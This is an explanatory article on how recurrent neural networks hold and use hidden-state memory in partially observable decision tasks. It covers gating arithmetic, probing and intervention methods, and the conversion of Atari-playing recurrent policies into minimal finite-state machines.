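# How recurrent networks use their memory in sequential decision tasks, and how it is explained

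## How a recurrent network stores and uses information over time

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. It computes each output from the current input and a vector of real numbers carried over from the previous step, called the hidden state or, informally, the network's memory. Researchers proposed such networks in the 1980s for modelling time series (Pascanu, 2012, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*). Two later designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014, led sequence modelling until they were overtaken by the Transformer, which uses the stored sequence itself instead of a running summary. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) states that the two designs were dominant for two decades.

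A recurrent network can also choose actions, in a game or on a robot. Its hidden state then lets an input from many steps ago affect the current action. The network's design does not assign a meaning to any number in the hidden state vector, so explaining the behaviour requires finding out what the vector holds and whether the actions depend on it.

### Decisions that depend on the past

In a sequential decision task, an agent (a person, program or robot) picks one action after another, and each action changes the situation in which it picks the next. The task is partially observable if the current input does not contain everything needed to choose the best action. For example, someone making soup can't tell by looking into the pot whether the salt has gone in, but the right next action depends on it. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*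 (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) gives two other examples: a spacecraft with a sensor that works only now and then, and a player of the strategy game StarCraft who looks at one part of the map while the rival builds in another.

The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, drawn from a distribution that depends on $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. The agent then receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state drawn from a distribution that depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action. A good policy makes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ large, where the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. Since one observation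 does not identify the state, the best action can depend on the whole history $(o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the best action can equivalently depend on the belief state, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given that history.

The history grows with every step, so an agent needs something shorter to work from. It can keep the last few observations. In *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a network without memory that controlled a simulated humanoid robot earned an average return of 77.9 from a single frame of observations and 99.1 from the latest eight, although the eight-frame result varied a good deal between training runs and sixteen frames did worse. A short window also omits earlier events that still matter, such as a cook having added salt twenty minutes ago. Eberhard, Muehlebach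 and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, point out that learning from a window quickly becomes intractable as the window grows.

A recurrent network instead keeps a summary of fixed size. According to Schlegel and colleagues, an ideal summary would give the same expected future reward on its own as it would when combined with the entire history. In the cook example, such a summary could be a single bit.

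### How the hidden state changes from step to step

A recurrent policy, in the description that Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, give, has three parts. With the steps numbered so that the newest observation can affect the current action, they are

$$f_t = \text{features}(o_t), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}, f_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

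The first part turns the observation, often an image, into a shorter vector of features $f_t$. The update $F$ combines these features with the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ to give the new one, $h_t$. The last part computes a score for each action from $h_t$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Training sets the weights in all three parts. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only $h_t$ changes while the network runs. An earlier observation can therefore influence the current action either through the hidden state or through the outside world, if an earlier action left a trace that the network can observe now.

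The simple recurrent network has the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W f_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ hold learned weights, and the function tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Each entry of $h_t$ is called a unit. At every step the update overwrites every unit, so an old value survives only if the weights rebuild it from the previous vector.

The GRU adds a direct way to leave a value alone. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translating between languages. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, use, it reads

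$$z_t = \sigma(W_z f_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r f_t + U_r h_{t-1}),$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W f_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big),$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate, which contains the proposed new values. The update gate $z_t$ sets, for each unit separately, how much of the candidate replaces the old value, so a unit keeps its old value when the gate is near 0 and takes the new one when it is near 1. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state is used to compute the candidate. Cho and colleagues defined the update gate the other way round, with $z$ as the share of the old value that remains, and both conventions are still used.

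An LSTM keeps a memory cell separate from its output. One gate controls how much old content the cell forgets, another controls how much new content it admits, and a third controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. A GRU ties the amounts forgotten and admitted together, and it exposes its whole state. Chung and colleagues compared both designs with a simple recurrent network. All three performed similarly on music, but the LSTM and GRU did far better on recordings of speech. On one speech dataset, the average test error (a negative log-probability, so lower is better) was 7.62 for the simple network, 0.88 for the GRU and 1.26 for the LSTM.

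Training through time treats the successive steps as the layers of one deep network with shared weights, and passes the error backwards through them to find how each weight should change. Implementations often stop this backward pass after a set number of steps to save computation. Each step back multiplies the error signal by another factor, so over long spans the contribution of an early hidden state becomes "either negligible or predominant" (*Recurrent neural networks*, 2024). Gates help because the error can pass back through the term $(1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1}$ without being shrunk by a tanh.

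Leaving out both the gates and the tanh gives a linear recurrence, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B f_t$, with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. Such recurrences, which include many state-space models, need little compute and have come back into use.

Some robots now use recurrent memory. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a recurrent policy of only 2,084 parameters that flew ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining for any of them. The policy's observations do not include how strong or how slow the motors are, so it has to infer what matters about them from how the quadrotor has just responded. For robot arms, *DRAM* (2026) describes a recurrent memory whose storage does not grow with the number of steps, and *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) adds a hidden state to an existing robot policy, π0.5, and carries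 it through whole episodes of a task. For agents trained by reward, Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, list state-space models alongside recurrent networks and Transformers as standard memory modules. Some language models use related recurrences. Mamba is built on state-space layers, and Griffin combines gated linear recurrences with attention over nearby text.

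### How long a stored value lasts

The equations allow a simple calculation of forgetting. Take a single unit whose gate stays at a constant $z$, and write $c_t$ for the new content:

$$h_t = (1 - z)\,h_{t-1} + z\,c_t.$$

Applying this $t$ times gives

$$h_t = (1 - z)^t h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} z(1 - z)^k c_{t-k}.$$

The first term is what remains of the original value. With $z = 0.01$, the unit keeps 99% of its value at each step, so about 60% remains after 50 steps ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). With $z = 0.5$, about 3% remains after 5 steps ($0.5^5 \approx 0.031$). The half-life is about 69 steps for $z = 0.01$ and one step for $z = 0.5$.

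The sum in the formula is a running average of everything that has arrived since, with recent content weighted most. Eberhard and colleagues study averages of this form, taken over the observations, as a memory by themselves, and show that in certain environments an agent learns from them with far fewer samples than it needs with a window. If the gate is constant, however, the same $z = 0.01$ that preserves an old value lets a new one in at only one hundredth of its strength. A GRU recomputes its gate at each step, so the gate can open when a cue arrives and close during the delay that follows.

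There is a condition on this arithmetic: the new content must not depend on the old value. Wang and colleagues (2026) construct a two-unit GRU in which every gate stands at one half. One unit forgets as the formula predicts. The other, which they call $w$, has the update

$$w_t = \tfrac12 w_{t-1} + \tfrac12 \tanh(2 w_{t-1}),$$

so that its new content comes from its own past. This unit has a fixed point, a value that the update returns unchanged, at about 0.96, and by symmetry another at −0.96. A small positive value grows towards the positive one and a small negative value falls towards the negative one. The unit discards half its content at every step and yet stores one bit, the sign, for as long as the network runs. Reading the gate alone would thus give the wrong idea of how long a network remembers.

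### Why the vector is hard to read

Training adjusts the weights until the actions earn reward or match those of a teacher, but it does not reserve a unit for the salt or the time. Koul and colleagues attribute the difficulty of interpreting the network's memory vectors to their size, their continuous values and the complicated gating that updates them. They also conjecture that in many cases the vector tracks a few discrete concepts. Even then, a concept may be spread over many units, and each unit may help represent several concepts.

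A linear network shows how little the individual numbers need to mean. Let

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B f_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

where $y_t$ holds the scores of the actions. Choose any invertible matrix $P$ and build a second network with the matrices $PAP^{-1}$, $PB$ and $CP^{-1}$, starting from $P h_0$. Its hidden state is $h'_t = P h_t$ at every step, since

$$h'_t = PAP^{-1} P h_{t-1} + PB f_t = P(A h_{t-1} + B f_t) = P h_t,$$

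and its scores are $CP^{-1} P h_t = C h_t$, the same as before. The two networks respond identically to every possible input, yet their hidden states consist of different numbers.

Suppose the first network used one unit for $x$, which is 1 if the salt is in and 0 if not, and another for the time $\tau$. A suitable $P$ gives a network whose units hold $x + \tau$ and $x - \tau$. Inspecting either unit alone would not reveal whether the salt is in, but half their sum is exactly $x$. In a simple recurrent network, the tanh acts on each unit separately, which removes most of the freedom to choose $P$ and leaves only renumbering units or flipping their signs. But the tanh does not make each unit stand for one thing, so it usually makes more sense to study a direction in the whole vector, meaning a weighted sum of the units.

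### Reactive and open-loop policies

A recurrent network can choose actions without using its memory, or without using its observations. A reactive policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. An open-loop policy chooses each action from the number of steps that have passed, regardless of the observations. A recurrent network can follow an open-loop policy by using its hidden state to count steps. Koul and colleagues built small test environments that require each kind of policy, and then found both kinds among recurrent networks they had trained on Atari video games.

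A recurrent network can control a walking robot almost open-loop, with little feedback from sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) trained an LSTM in simulation to control the Mini Pupper 2, a cheap four-legged robot whose motors respond 76 milliseconds late. On the real robot, only 6 of the 60 input values came from sensors, all about balance. A learned model of the motors predicted the joint positions, replacing measurements, and the legs still kept a steady rhythm of about 2.8 cycles per second. When the joint readings were delayed by a further 320 milliseconds in simulation, the amplitude of leg movement was 0.49 with the LSTM but fell to 0.16 with a network without memory.

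Weddington and colleagues conclude that the hidden state generates the rhythm by itself. For this one robot, they have good evidence that the rhythm can continue without measured joint positions. It is less certain that the hidden state generates it, because the network's inputs also include its own previous actions. With all joint readings set to zero, the LSTM's gait had a correlation of 0.826 with its normal gait, but the correlation for the memoryless network was still 0.698. The memoryless network has no hidden state, so whatever it preserved of its gait must have come from its remaining inputs, which were also available to the LSTM.

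### Four questions about a memory

The robot illustrates four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the behaviour needs memory, what the memory encodes, how each step updates it, and whether the actions depend on what it encodes. Answering one does not answer the others, and researchers use different methods for each.

Comparing scores with and without a memory seems the obvious way to find out whether behaviour needs one. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, explain why this can mislead. Adding a memory also adds parameters and makes training harder, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to remembering. Their remedy is a set of paired games with the same rules, where one version shows the full situation and the other hides part of it. They then compute two differences in average score:

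$$\text{observability gap} = J(\text{memory, full}) - J(\text{memory, partial}),$$

$$\text{memory bias} = J(\text{memory, full}) - J(\text{no memory, full}).$$

The gap measures how much the agent loses by having to infer what it cannot see. The bias measures the side effects of having a memory in a game that does not require one. Of two architectures, the Gated Delta Net had a gap 0.090 smaller than the MinGRU's, which means it recovered the hidden information better, but its bias was 0.091 more negative. These differences cancelled out, so the two earned nearly equal scores in the partly hidden games, 0.469 for the Gated Delta Net and 0.471 for the MinGRU.

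Scores also describe what a task demands, and a particular network may do something the task does not demand. A saliency map gives a first look at this. It is a picture showing how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output, and one common way to make it is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one altered a pixel slightly. Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the calculation back through the memory. For an old observation $o_t$ and a later step $n$ they compute

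$$\sum_a \left\| \frac{\partial Q(\hat s_n, a)}{\partial o_t} \right\|^2,$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the summary that the memory provides and $Q(\hat s_n, a)$ is the network's estimate of the future reward after action $a$. In the fully visible games the current frame contains all that matters. Even so, frames from the first two thirds of an episode had a marked effect on the estimates, in every architecture tested, although the networks had a connection that let them bypass the memory.

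A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can understate the influence of an early observation. Suppose such an observation pushes the one-bit unit described earlier to its positive side, and a later action depends on the unit's sign. Near the value 0.96, each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.58, so 20 steps shrink it by a factor of roughly 50,000. A saliency map based on the gradient would then show the early observation as almost irrelevant, even though it decided the action. Saliency maps also don't show what the network computed from the input, only where in the input the influence comes from.

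Researchers usually study what the memory contains with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the hidden state. They record the hidden state and the true value of the quantity, such as whether the salt is in, at each step of many runs, then fit a formula such as $\hat q_t = v \cdot h_t + b$. If the formula predicts well on runs not used for fitting, the hidden state contains information about the quantity. If it predicts poorly, the information may still be there in a form the formula can't capture. Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two units that hold $r\cos\varphi$ and $r\sin\varphi$, where $r$ depends on past inputs and the angle $\varphi$ on the starting state. When the angle can take any value, no weighted sum of the two units gives $r$, but the sum of their squares gives $r^2$, so a linear probe would miss information that a probe with squared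 terms would find.

Explaining how the memory changes requires following the hidden state from step to step to see which observations change it, where it settles when the input stays constant, and whether two different histories lead to the same state. A probe that succeeds at each step separately does not show how one value leads to the next.

Successful decoding also does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a cook's network has two units, one that records whether the salt is in and one that counts minutes. The policy adds salt exactly when the first unit reads 0, and the counter has no effect on that unit. A probe can recover the time perfectly, but changing the counter would not change the cook's behavior. A probe can also succeed because the quantity it decodes is correlated with one the network stores. If the salt always goes in at minute ten during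 training, a probe for "more than ten minutes have passed" will succeed on a network that stores only whether the salt is in.

A recurrent network can retain information even when its recurrent weights are random and untrained. Wang and colleagues (2026) gave recurrent networks random weights, froze the recurrent part, and trained only the layers that process its output. In one test, the network receives a one-bit cue at the first step, then zeros, and must report the cue at the end. The frozen GRU succeeded every time with delays of up to 128 steps, as did a fully trained GRU. Plain decay through a gate fixed at one half could not achieve this, since it would shrink the cue to $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, of its original size, so the cue must survive in some other way. A frozen linear recurrent unit, a kind of state-space model, succeeded with delays of up to 256 steps, compared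 with 512 for its trained version. Across 18 partially observable tasks, the frozen GRU earned 88.7% of the trained one's return. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed at counting tasks.

A hidden state can therefore contain information about past inputs before any training, when the rest of the network has not learned to use it, and a probe could still recover that information. A probing result means more if the researcher also fits the probe to an untrained copy of the network and to the current observation alone, and reports how much better the probe does on the trained memory. Even a large difference would show only what the memory encodes, not whether the network uses it.

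Testing whether a network uses the information it stores requires an intervention, which means altering the hidden state or the input and measuring how the behaviour changes. Resetting the whole hidden state at every step tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Altering only the direction that a probe has identified tests whether the network uses that direction. If the network uses it to remember whether the salt is in, then moving it from "in" to "not in" should make the cook reach for the salt and leave the other actions mostly unchanged.

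Interventions can put a network into a state that never arises in normal operation. Wang and colleagues (2025) added noise to a single past frame and found that the network's estimates of future reward, and sometimes its preferred action, changed long afterwards. But the noisy frame was unlike anything in training, so the part of the network that processes images might have caused these changes. They therefore also shuffled the first few observations of each episode, so that every frame was ordinary and only the order was unusual, and the later decisions again changed. When intervening on the hidden state itself, researchers can take a similar precaution by inserting values recorded from another run of the same network instead of arbitrary numbers, although a mixture of two real states may still be one that the network would never reach.

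## Atari players converted into finite-state machines

A finite-state machine has a memory a person can read in full. The machine is always in one state from a fixed list, and a table gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Koul and colleagues conjectured that a recurrent network's memory vector tracks only a few discrete concepts. If so, a short list of states should be able to replace the vector without spoiling the behaviour, and a researcher could study the table instead of the vector's numbers. They tried this on recurrent networks that played six Atari games, using a method that grew out of earlier work on networks that classify strings.

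### Automata from networks trained on formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if it finishes in a state marked "accept". Two states are enough for this example, because the automaton only has to switch states at each 1. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

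Like a finite-state machine, a recurrent network that classifies strings moves from state to state, but its states are vectors. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to turn them into an automaton. The procedure starts from the initial vector, feeds in each possible symbol, records the resulting vectors as new states and repeats this from each new state. If two sequences lead to indistinguishable vectors, those vectors count as the same state. If the list of states stops growing, the recorded moves form the automaton's table. The difficulty is deciding which vectors to treat as the same.

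According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues proposed the first method for extracting a finite-state machine from a recurrent network in 1991 and 1992. They clustered the network's hidden vectors and treated each cluster as a state. The paper also cites Casey's 1996 proof that if a network robustly learns a regular language, its hidden states must be organised to correspond to an automaton for that language.

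Omlin and Giles (1996) divided the range of each unit into $q$ equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden vectors into $q^d$ boxes for a network with $d$ units, and they used each box as a state. Their networks had eight units, so two intervals per unit would give 256 boxes, but a network with 50 units would have about $10^{15}$. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) ran this method on larger networks with two intervals per unit and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The method did not finish, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. These automata covered almost no strings of length 1,000, although they were often over 99% accurate on the strings they did cover.

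Weiss and colleagues instead used L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample. A trained network can serve as the teacher for membership queries, since answering one only requires running the string through the network.

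Equivalence queries are harder to answer because no one can run every string through the network. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second automaton from a coarse division of the hidden-state space and compare it with the one L\* proposes. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run that string through the network. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If the division was too coarse, the method splits one of its regions. Even when the two automata agree, they may not match the network.

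Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, small languages of 0s and 1s that have served as a benchmark since 1982. It recovered the correct automaton from each of seven networks in under two seconds. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but accepted the invalid address "25.net". The method could not extract a representative automaton from that network within 400 seconds, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton would describe what the network had learned.

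Koul and colleagues give two reasons not to apply such methods directly to policies. These automata only accept or reject, whereas a player must choose among several actions. The automaton is also separate from the network and serves only as a proxy for its behaviour. Their own method puts the discrete states inside the network, where further training can correct errors.

### Reading a Moore machine

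A Moore machine is a finite-state machine with an action attached to each state. At each step, it reads an observation symbol, looks up the next state in its transition table, moves to that state, and takes the attached action.

An example game has two actions, up and down. Its observation symbol is *a* if the ball is above the paddle and *b* if it is below. A machine playing it outputs up in state U and down in state D. The table shows three different machines with these states and symbols, and each entry is the next state.

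| Current state | Machine 1, on *a* | Machine 1, on *b* | Machine 2, on *a* | Machine 2, on *b* | Machine 3, on *a* | Machine 3, on *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | U | D | D | D | U | D |
| D | U | D | U | U | D | D |

In machine 1, each column contains the same state throughout, so the policy is reactive: the current symbol alone determines the next action. In machine 2, the two columns are identical, so the symbol makes no difference. This machine has an open-loop policy, alternating between up and down wherever the ball is. Merging *a* and *b* into a single symbol would not change its behavior.

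Machine 3 uses both its memory and its observations. Starting from U, it moves up until the ball is first below the paddle, then moves down for the rest of the game. Its state records whether *b* has ever occurred.

### From a recurrent policy to a table

Koul and colleagues ran a trained policy and recorded its features $f_t$ and hidden states $h_t$. For the Atari players, they let the policy play for a random number of steps and then, with probability 0.3, replaced each action it chose with a random one. This noise produced a wider range of situations, which made the next stage more robust.

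That next stage trains two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. Here each unit of the middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and Koul and colleagues call the result a quantised bottleneck network. With an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, its output is

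$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

The Atari players' hidden states have 32 units, and the middle layers that encode them have 64 or 128. Since the middle layer is wider than its input, it restricts the encoding only by limiting each unit to three values. Sixty-four such units have $3^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$, possible settings, but the approach is practical because a running network visits only a tiny fraction of them.

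An ordinary tanh unit is a poor fit for three values. Its slope is close to 1 around zero, so training has difficulty in holding it near enough to zero to produce the middle value. Koul and colleagues therefore use

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which is flat at zero, since the slopes of its two terms there are 1.5 and −1.5. An input of 0.2 gives $\phi(0.2) \approx 0.03$, which rounds to 0, and an input of 1 gives $\phi(1) \approx 0.64$, which rounds to 1. All inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 round to 0. With tanh, the corresponding range would be only −0.55 to 0.55.

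Rounding causes another difficulty, because training relies on gradients. If $u = 0.64$, a slight change in $u$ leaves the rounded value at 1, so the gradient is zero and gives no indication of how to improve the encoder. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass but treats rounding as if it did nothing on the backward pass. *Remember what you did?* (2026), a paper on robot memory, writes the estimator with an operator sg that leaves a value unchanged but counts as a constant when one computes gradients. Applied to rounding, this gives

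$$\tilde u = u + \text{sg}[\text{round}(u) - u].$$

The value of $\tilde u$ is $\text{round}(u)$, but its derivative with respect to $u$ is 1. So training increases $u$ if a larger $\tilde u$ would reduce the error. A small increase has no immediate effect, but after enough small increases $u$ crosses a rounding boundary and the output changes.

Koul and colleagues then insert the two autoencoders into the policy at the points where the features and the hidden state pass to the next computation. The update becomes

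$$h_t = F\big(b_h(h_{t-1}),\, b_f(f_t)\big),$$

where $b_h$ and $b_f$ are the autoencoders for hidden states and features. If both reproduced their inputs perfectly, the policy would behave exactly as before. But everything it carries from one step to the next now passes through a discrete code.

The reproduction is never perfect, so the new network may play worse than the original. Koul and colleagues then fine-tune it on recorded runs of the original policy, training it to match the probability the original gave each action. This made training much more stable than using only the chosen action. For example, if the original gave moving up a probability of 0.55 and moving down 0.45, the new network learns that the two moves were almost equally likely.

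The finite-state machine's table comes from running the discrete network and recording, at each step, the previous hidden-state code, the feature code, the new hidden-state code and the action. Each distinct hidden-state code becomes a state of the machine, and each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol.

This table usually has far more states than necessary, so the last stage minimises it. Suppose a machine has two states with the action up, U1 and U2. On *a*, each leads to the other, and on *b*, both lead to D. No future sequence of observations could make them produce different actions, so one state can replace both. Minimisation starts by grouping the states by action, then repeatedly splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol. When no group needs splitting, each becomes one state. Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols with identical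 columns, as in machine 2 above.

The recorded runs may not contain every combination of state and symbol, so the table can have blank cells. Koul and colleagues use a minimisation algorithm, published by Paull and Unger in 1959, that was designed for such tables. A blank cell does not prevent the algorithm from merging two states, so the finished machine may prescribe actions for situations in which no one has observed the network.

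### Tests with known machines

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In their Mode Counter environments, one of four modes is active at each step, and the agent must choose the action that matches it. Each mode lasts for a set number of steps. The agent sees only a number between 0 and 1, not the mode or how long it has lasted. At certain steps the number falls in the quarter of that interval assigned to the active mode, and at all other steps it is random.

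Three versions require different uses of memory. In Amnesia, each mode lasts one step and the observation always identifies it, so a reactive policy is optimal. In Blind, the observations give no information, but the modes follow a fixed order, so the agent has to count. In Tracker, a mode can last several steps and the observation identifies it only on the first step, so the agent must remember the mode and count the steps until the next informative observation.

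Each policy had a GRU of eight units and learned by imitating the optimal policy. For every environment, Koul and colleagues tried all four combinations of four or eight units in the middle layers of the two autoencoders. Eleven of the twelve resulting networks played perfectly, some only after fine-tuning. One Blind player fell to 78% when they inserted the autoencoders but recovered fully after fine-tuning.

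The minimal machines from these eleven networks matched the correct ones exactly. The machines for Amnesia had four states and four symbols, those for Blind had ten states and one symbol, and those for Tracker had ten states and four symbols. Before minimisation, the smallest Blind network had six observation symbols, although none of them affected its actions. Merging the identical columns reduced the six symbols to one, which showed that the policy was open-loop.

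The remaining network, a Tracker player with four units in each middle layer, reached only 98%, and its minimal machine had 50 states instead of ten. The policy remained perfect when either autoencoder was inserted alone, so Koul and colleagues attribute the failure to the combined errors of the two. Small reconstruction errors can therefore make the machine much larger while barely changing the score.

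For the Tomita grammars, the two actions were "accept" and "reject", and a ten-unit GRU received a reward at the end of each string if its answer was right. The input symbols were already discrete, so only the hidden state needed an autoencoder. The method recovered the known minimal machine for six of the seven grammars with 16 units in the autoencoder's middle layer, and for five with eight units.

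Grammar 6 failed at both sizes. It accepts strings in which the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three, so three states can recognise it, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12. The original network was only 99% accurate on this grammar. Grammar 5, which requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, failed at the smaller size. Its original network was 100% accurate, but the discrete version was 96% accurate, and its minimal machine had 115 states instead of four.

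Both grammars may be difficult because every symbol changes the state, and no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. A network that makes one wrong transition therefore stays in the wrong state until another error cancels the first. Errors matter less in Grammar 1, which accepts only strings of 1s, because after the first 0 the answer is "reject" whatever follows.

A recovered machine is stronger evidence than a test score. The test strings were at most 50 symbols long, so a perfect score does not show how the network treats longer ones. The discrete network always makes the same transition from the same code and symbol, so once the runs have filled every reachable cell of its transition table, the table describes its behaviour on strings of any length. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) argues for measuring reward and state encoding separately. In its tests, an agent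 tries to steer a hidden automaton into an accepting state. The researchers know the automaton's state at every step, so they can check both whether the agent earns reward and whether its network encodes that state.

### Six Atari games

No one knew in advance what finite-state machine an Atari player should convert into, or whether a small one existed. Koul and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each of six games. Each policy received one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale image at a time, which four convolutional layers turned into features for a GRU. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same result.

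The table gives the range over four combinations of middle-layer sizes, with scores after any fine-tuning.

| Game | Original score | Score after conversion | States before minimisation | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
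| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The Freeway player has the simplest machine, with one state and one action: it always moves up. A list of its actions would also have shown this. The Bowling machine is more informative. It performs an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, regardless of the images, which Koul and colleagues note is not obvious from watching the player.

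There is good evidence that the Bowling player does not need the images to earn its usual score of 60. Its feature autoencoder produced only one code even before minimisation, so the rest of the network received the same features at every step. Inserting the autoencoder therefore removed all visual information, yet the player still scored 60 without fine-tuning. The original network might still react to an unfamiliar image.

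In Pong, the smallest machine had three states, one for each action, and ten observation symbols. The observation symbol alone determined the next state, as in machine 1. Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong player is reactive and does not need memory.

The Pong result is less secure than the one for Bowling. Before minimisation, the Pong machine had 373 states and 372 symbols, so its table had almost 139,000 cells. Unless nearly every state occurred with nearly every symbol, most of these cells were blank. In a deterministic game, a player that always starts the same way and makes the same choices sees the same sequence of images. If each image had its own symbol, one could write any sequence of actions as a rule from symbols to actions, even if the network had produced the sequence by counting steps. A reactive machine would then fit the recorded runs whether or not the network was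 reactive.

The minimal machine can also vary between attempts on the same game, so its number of symbols does not depend on the game alone. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) criticise minimisation for merging situations that differ in meaning. They again extracted machines from Bowling players that scored 60. With 64 units in the middle layer for the hidden state and 100 in the middle layer for the features, they obtained a minimal machine with four states and 12 symbols. The earlier work had produced 33 states and one symbol with the same sizes.

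When Koul and colleagues inserted the autoencoders into the Breakout player, its score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning restored it to only about half the original. They trace the remaining losses in Breakout and Space Invaders to poor reconstruction in rare situations. In Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the converted player doesn't press it and the game runs out of time. A situation this rare adds little to the average reconstruction error, so an autoencoder can reproduce almost every hidden state well and still fail on one that the player needs to continue the game.

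*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that the conversion changes the agent, and that the original agent behaves like the extracted machine but does not work that way internally. This is a serious problem for Breakout, where the machine describes a retrained network that plays half as well as the original. It is less serious for Bowling and Freeway, where the original weights earned the full score as soon as the autoencoders were in place, so the network's own update can run on a discrete memory.

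Even an accurate machine leaves much unexplained, because its symbols have no stated meanings. Each of Pong's ten symbols stands for a collection of images, but the table does not show what those images have in common, which could be the position of the ball, the opponent's paddle or something else. According to their tables, the players for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations, but Koul and colleagues did not try to interpret the individual states. For Boxing, that would mean working through 13 or 14 states and at least 79 symbols.

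### Later uses

Later researchers have often wanted a finite memory for verification. If they know the environment's probabilities, they can combine them with a finite-state controller to calculate its expected reward exactly, whereas they generally have to use simulations to estimate the expected reward of a recurrent network with continuous memory. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) adapts the quantised bottleneck for this purpose, placing it just before the layer that produces the action probabilities.

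Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, compared the bottleneck with grouping the hidden states using k-means++, a simpler and standard clustering algorithm. They trained recurrent policies for four tasks with uncertain probabilities, including aircraft collision avoidance. Clustering gave the best results overall. Training the bottleneck together with the policy sometimes worked better than adding it afterwards but was less stable. Because their tasks have a finite list of observations, they could avoid blank cells in the transition table by computing the network's next state for every combination of memory state and observation, instead of waiting for each to occur in a run. They still describe the best way to extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network as an open problem.

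In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in the quantised bottleneck: the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory cannot change at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. In their replacement, the user fixes the number of memory states in advance, and a second network learns the probability of moving to each one. During training, they replace the random choice with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel softmax, so they do not need the straight-through estimator.

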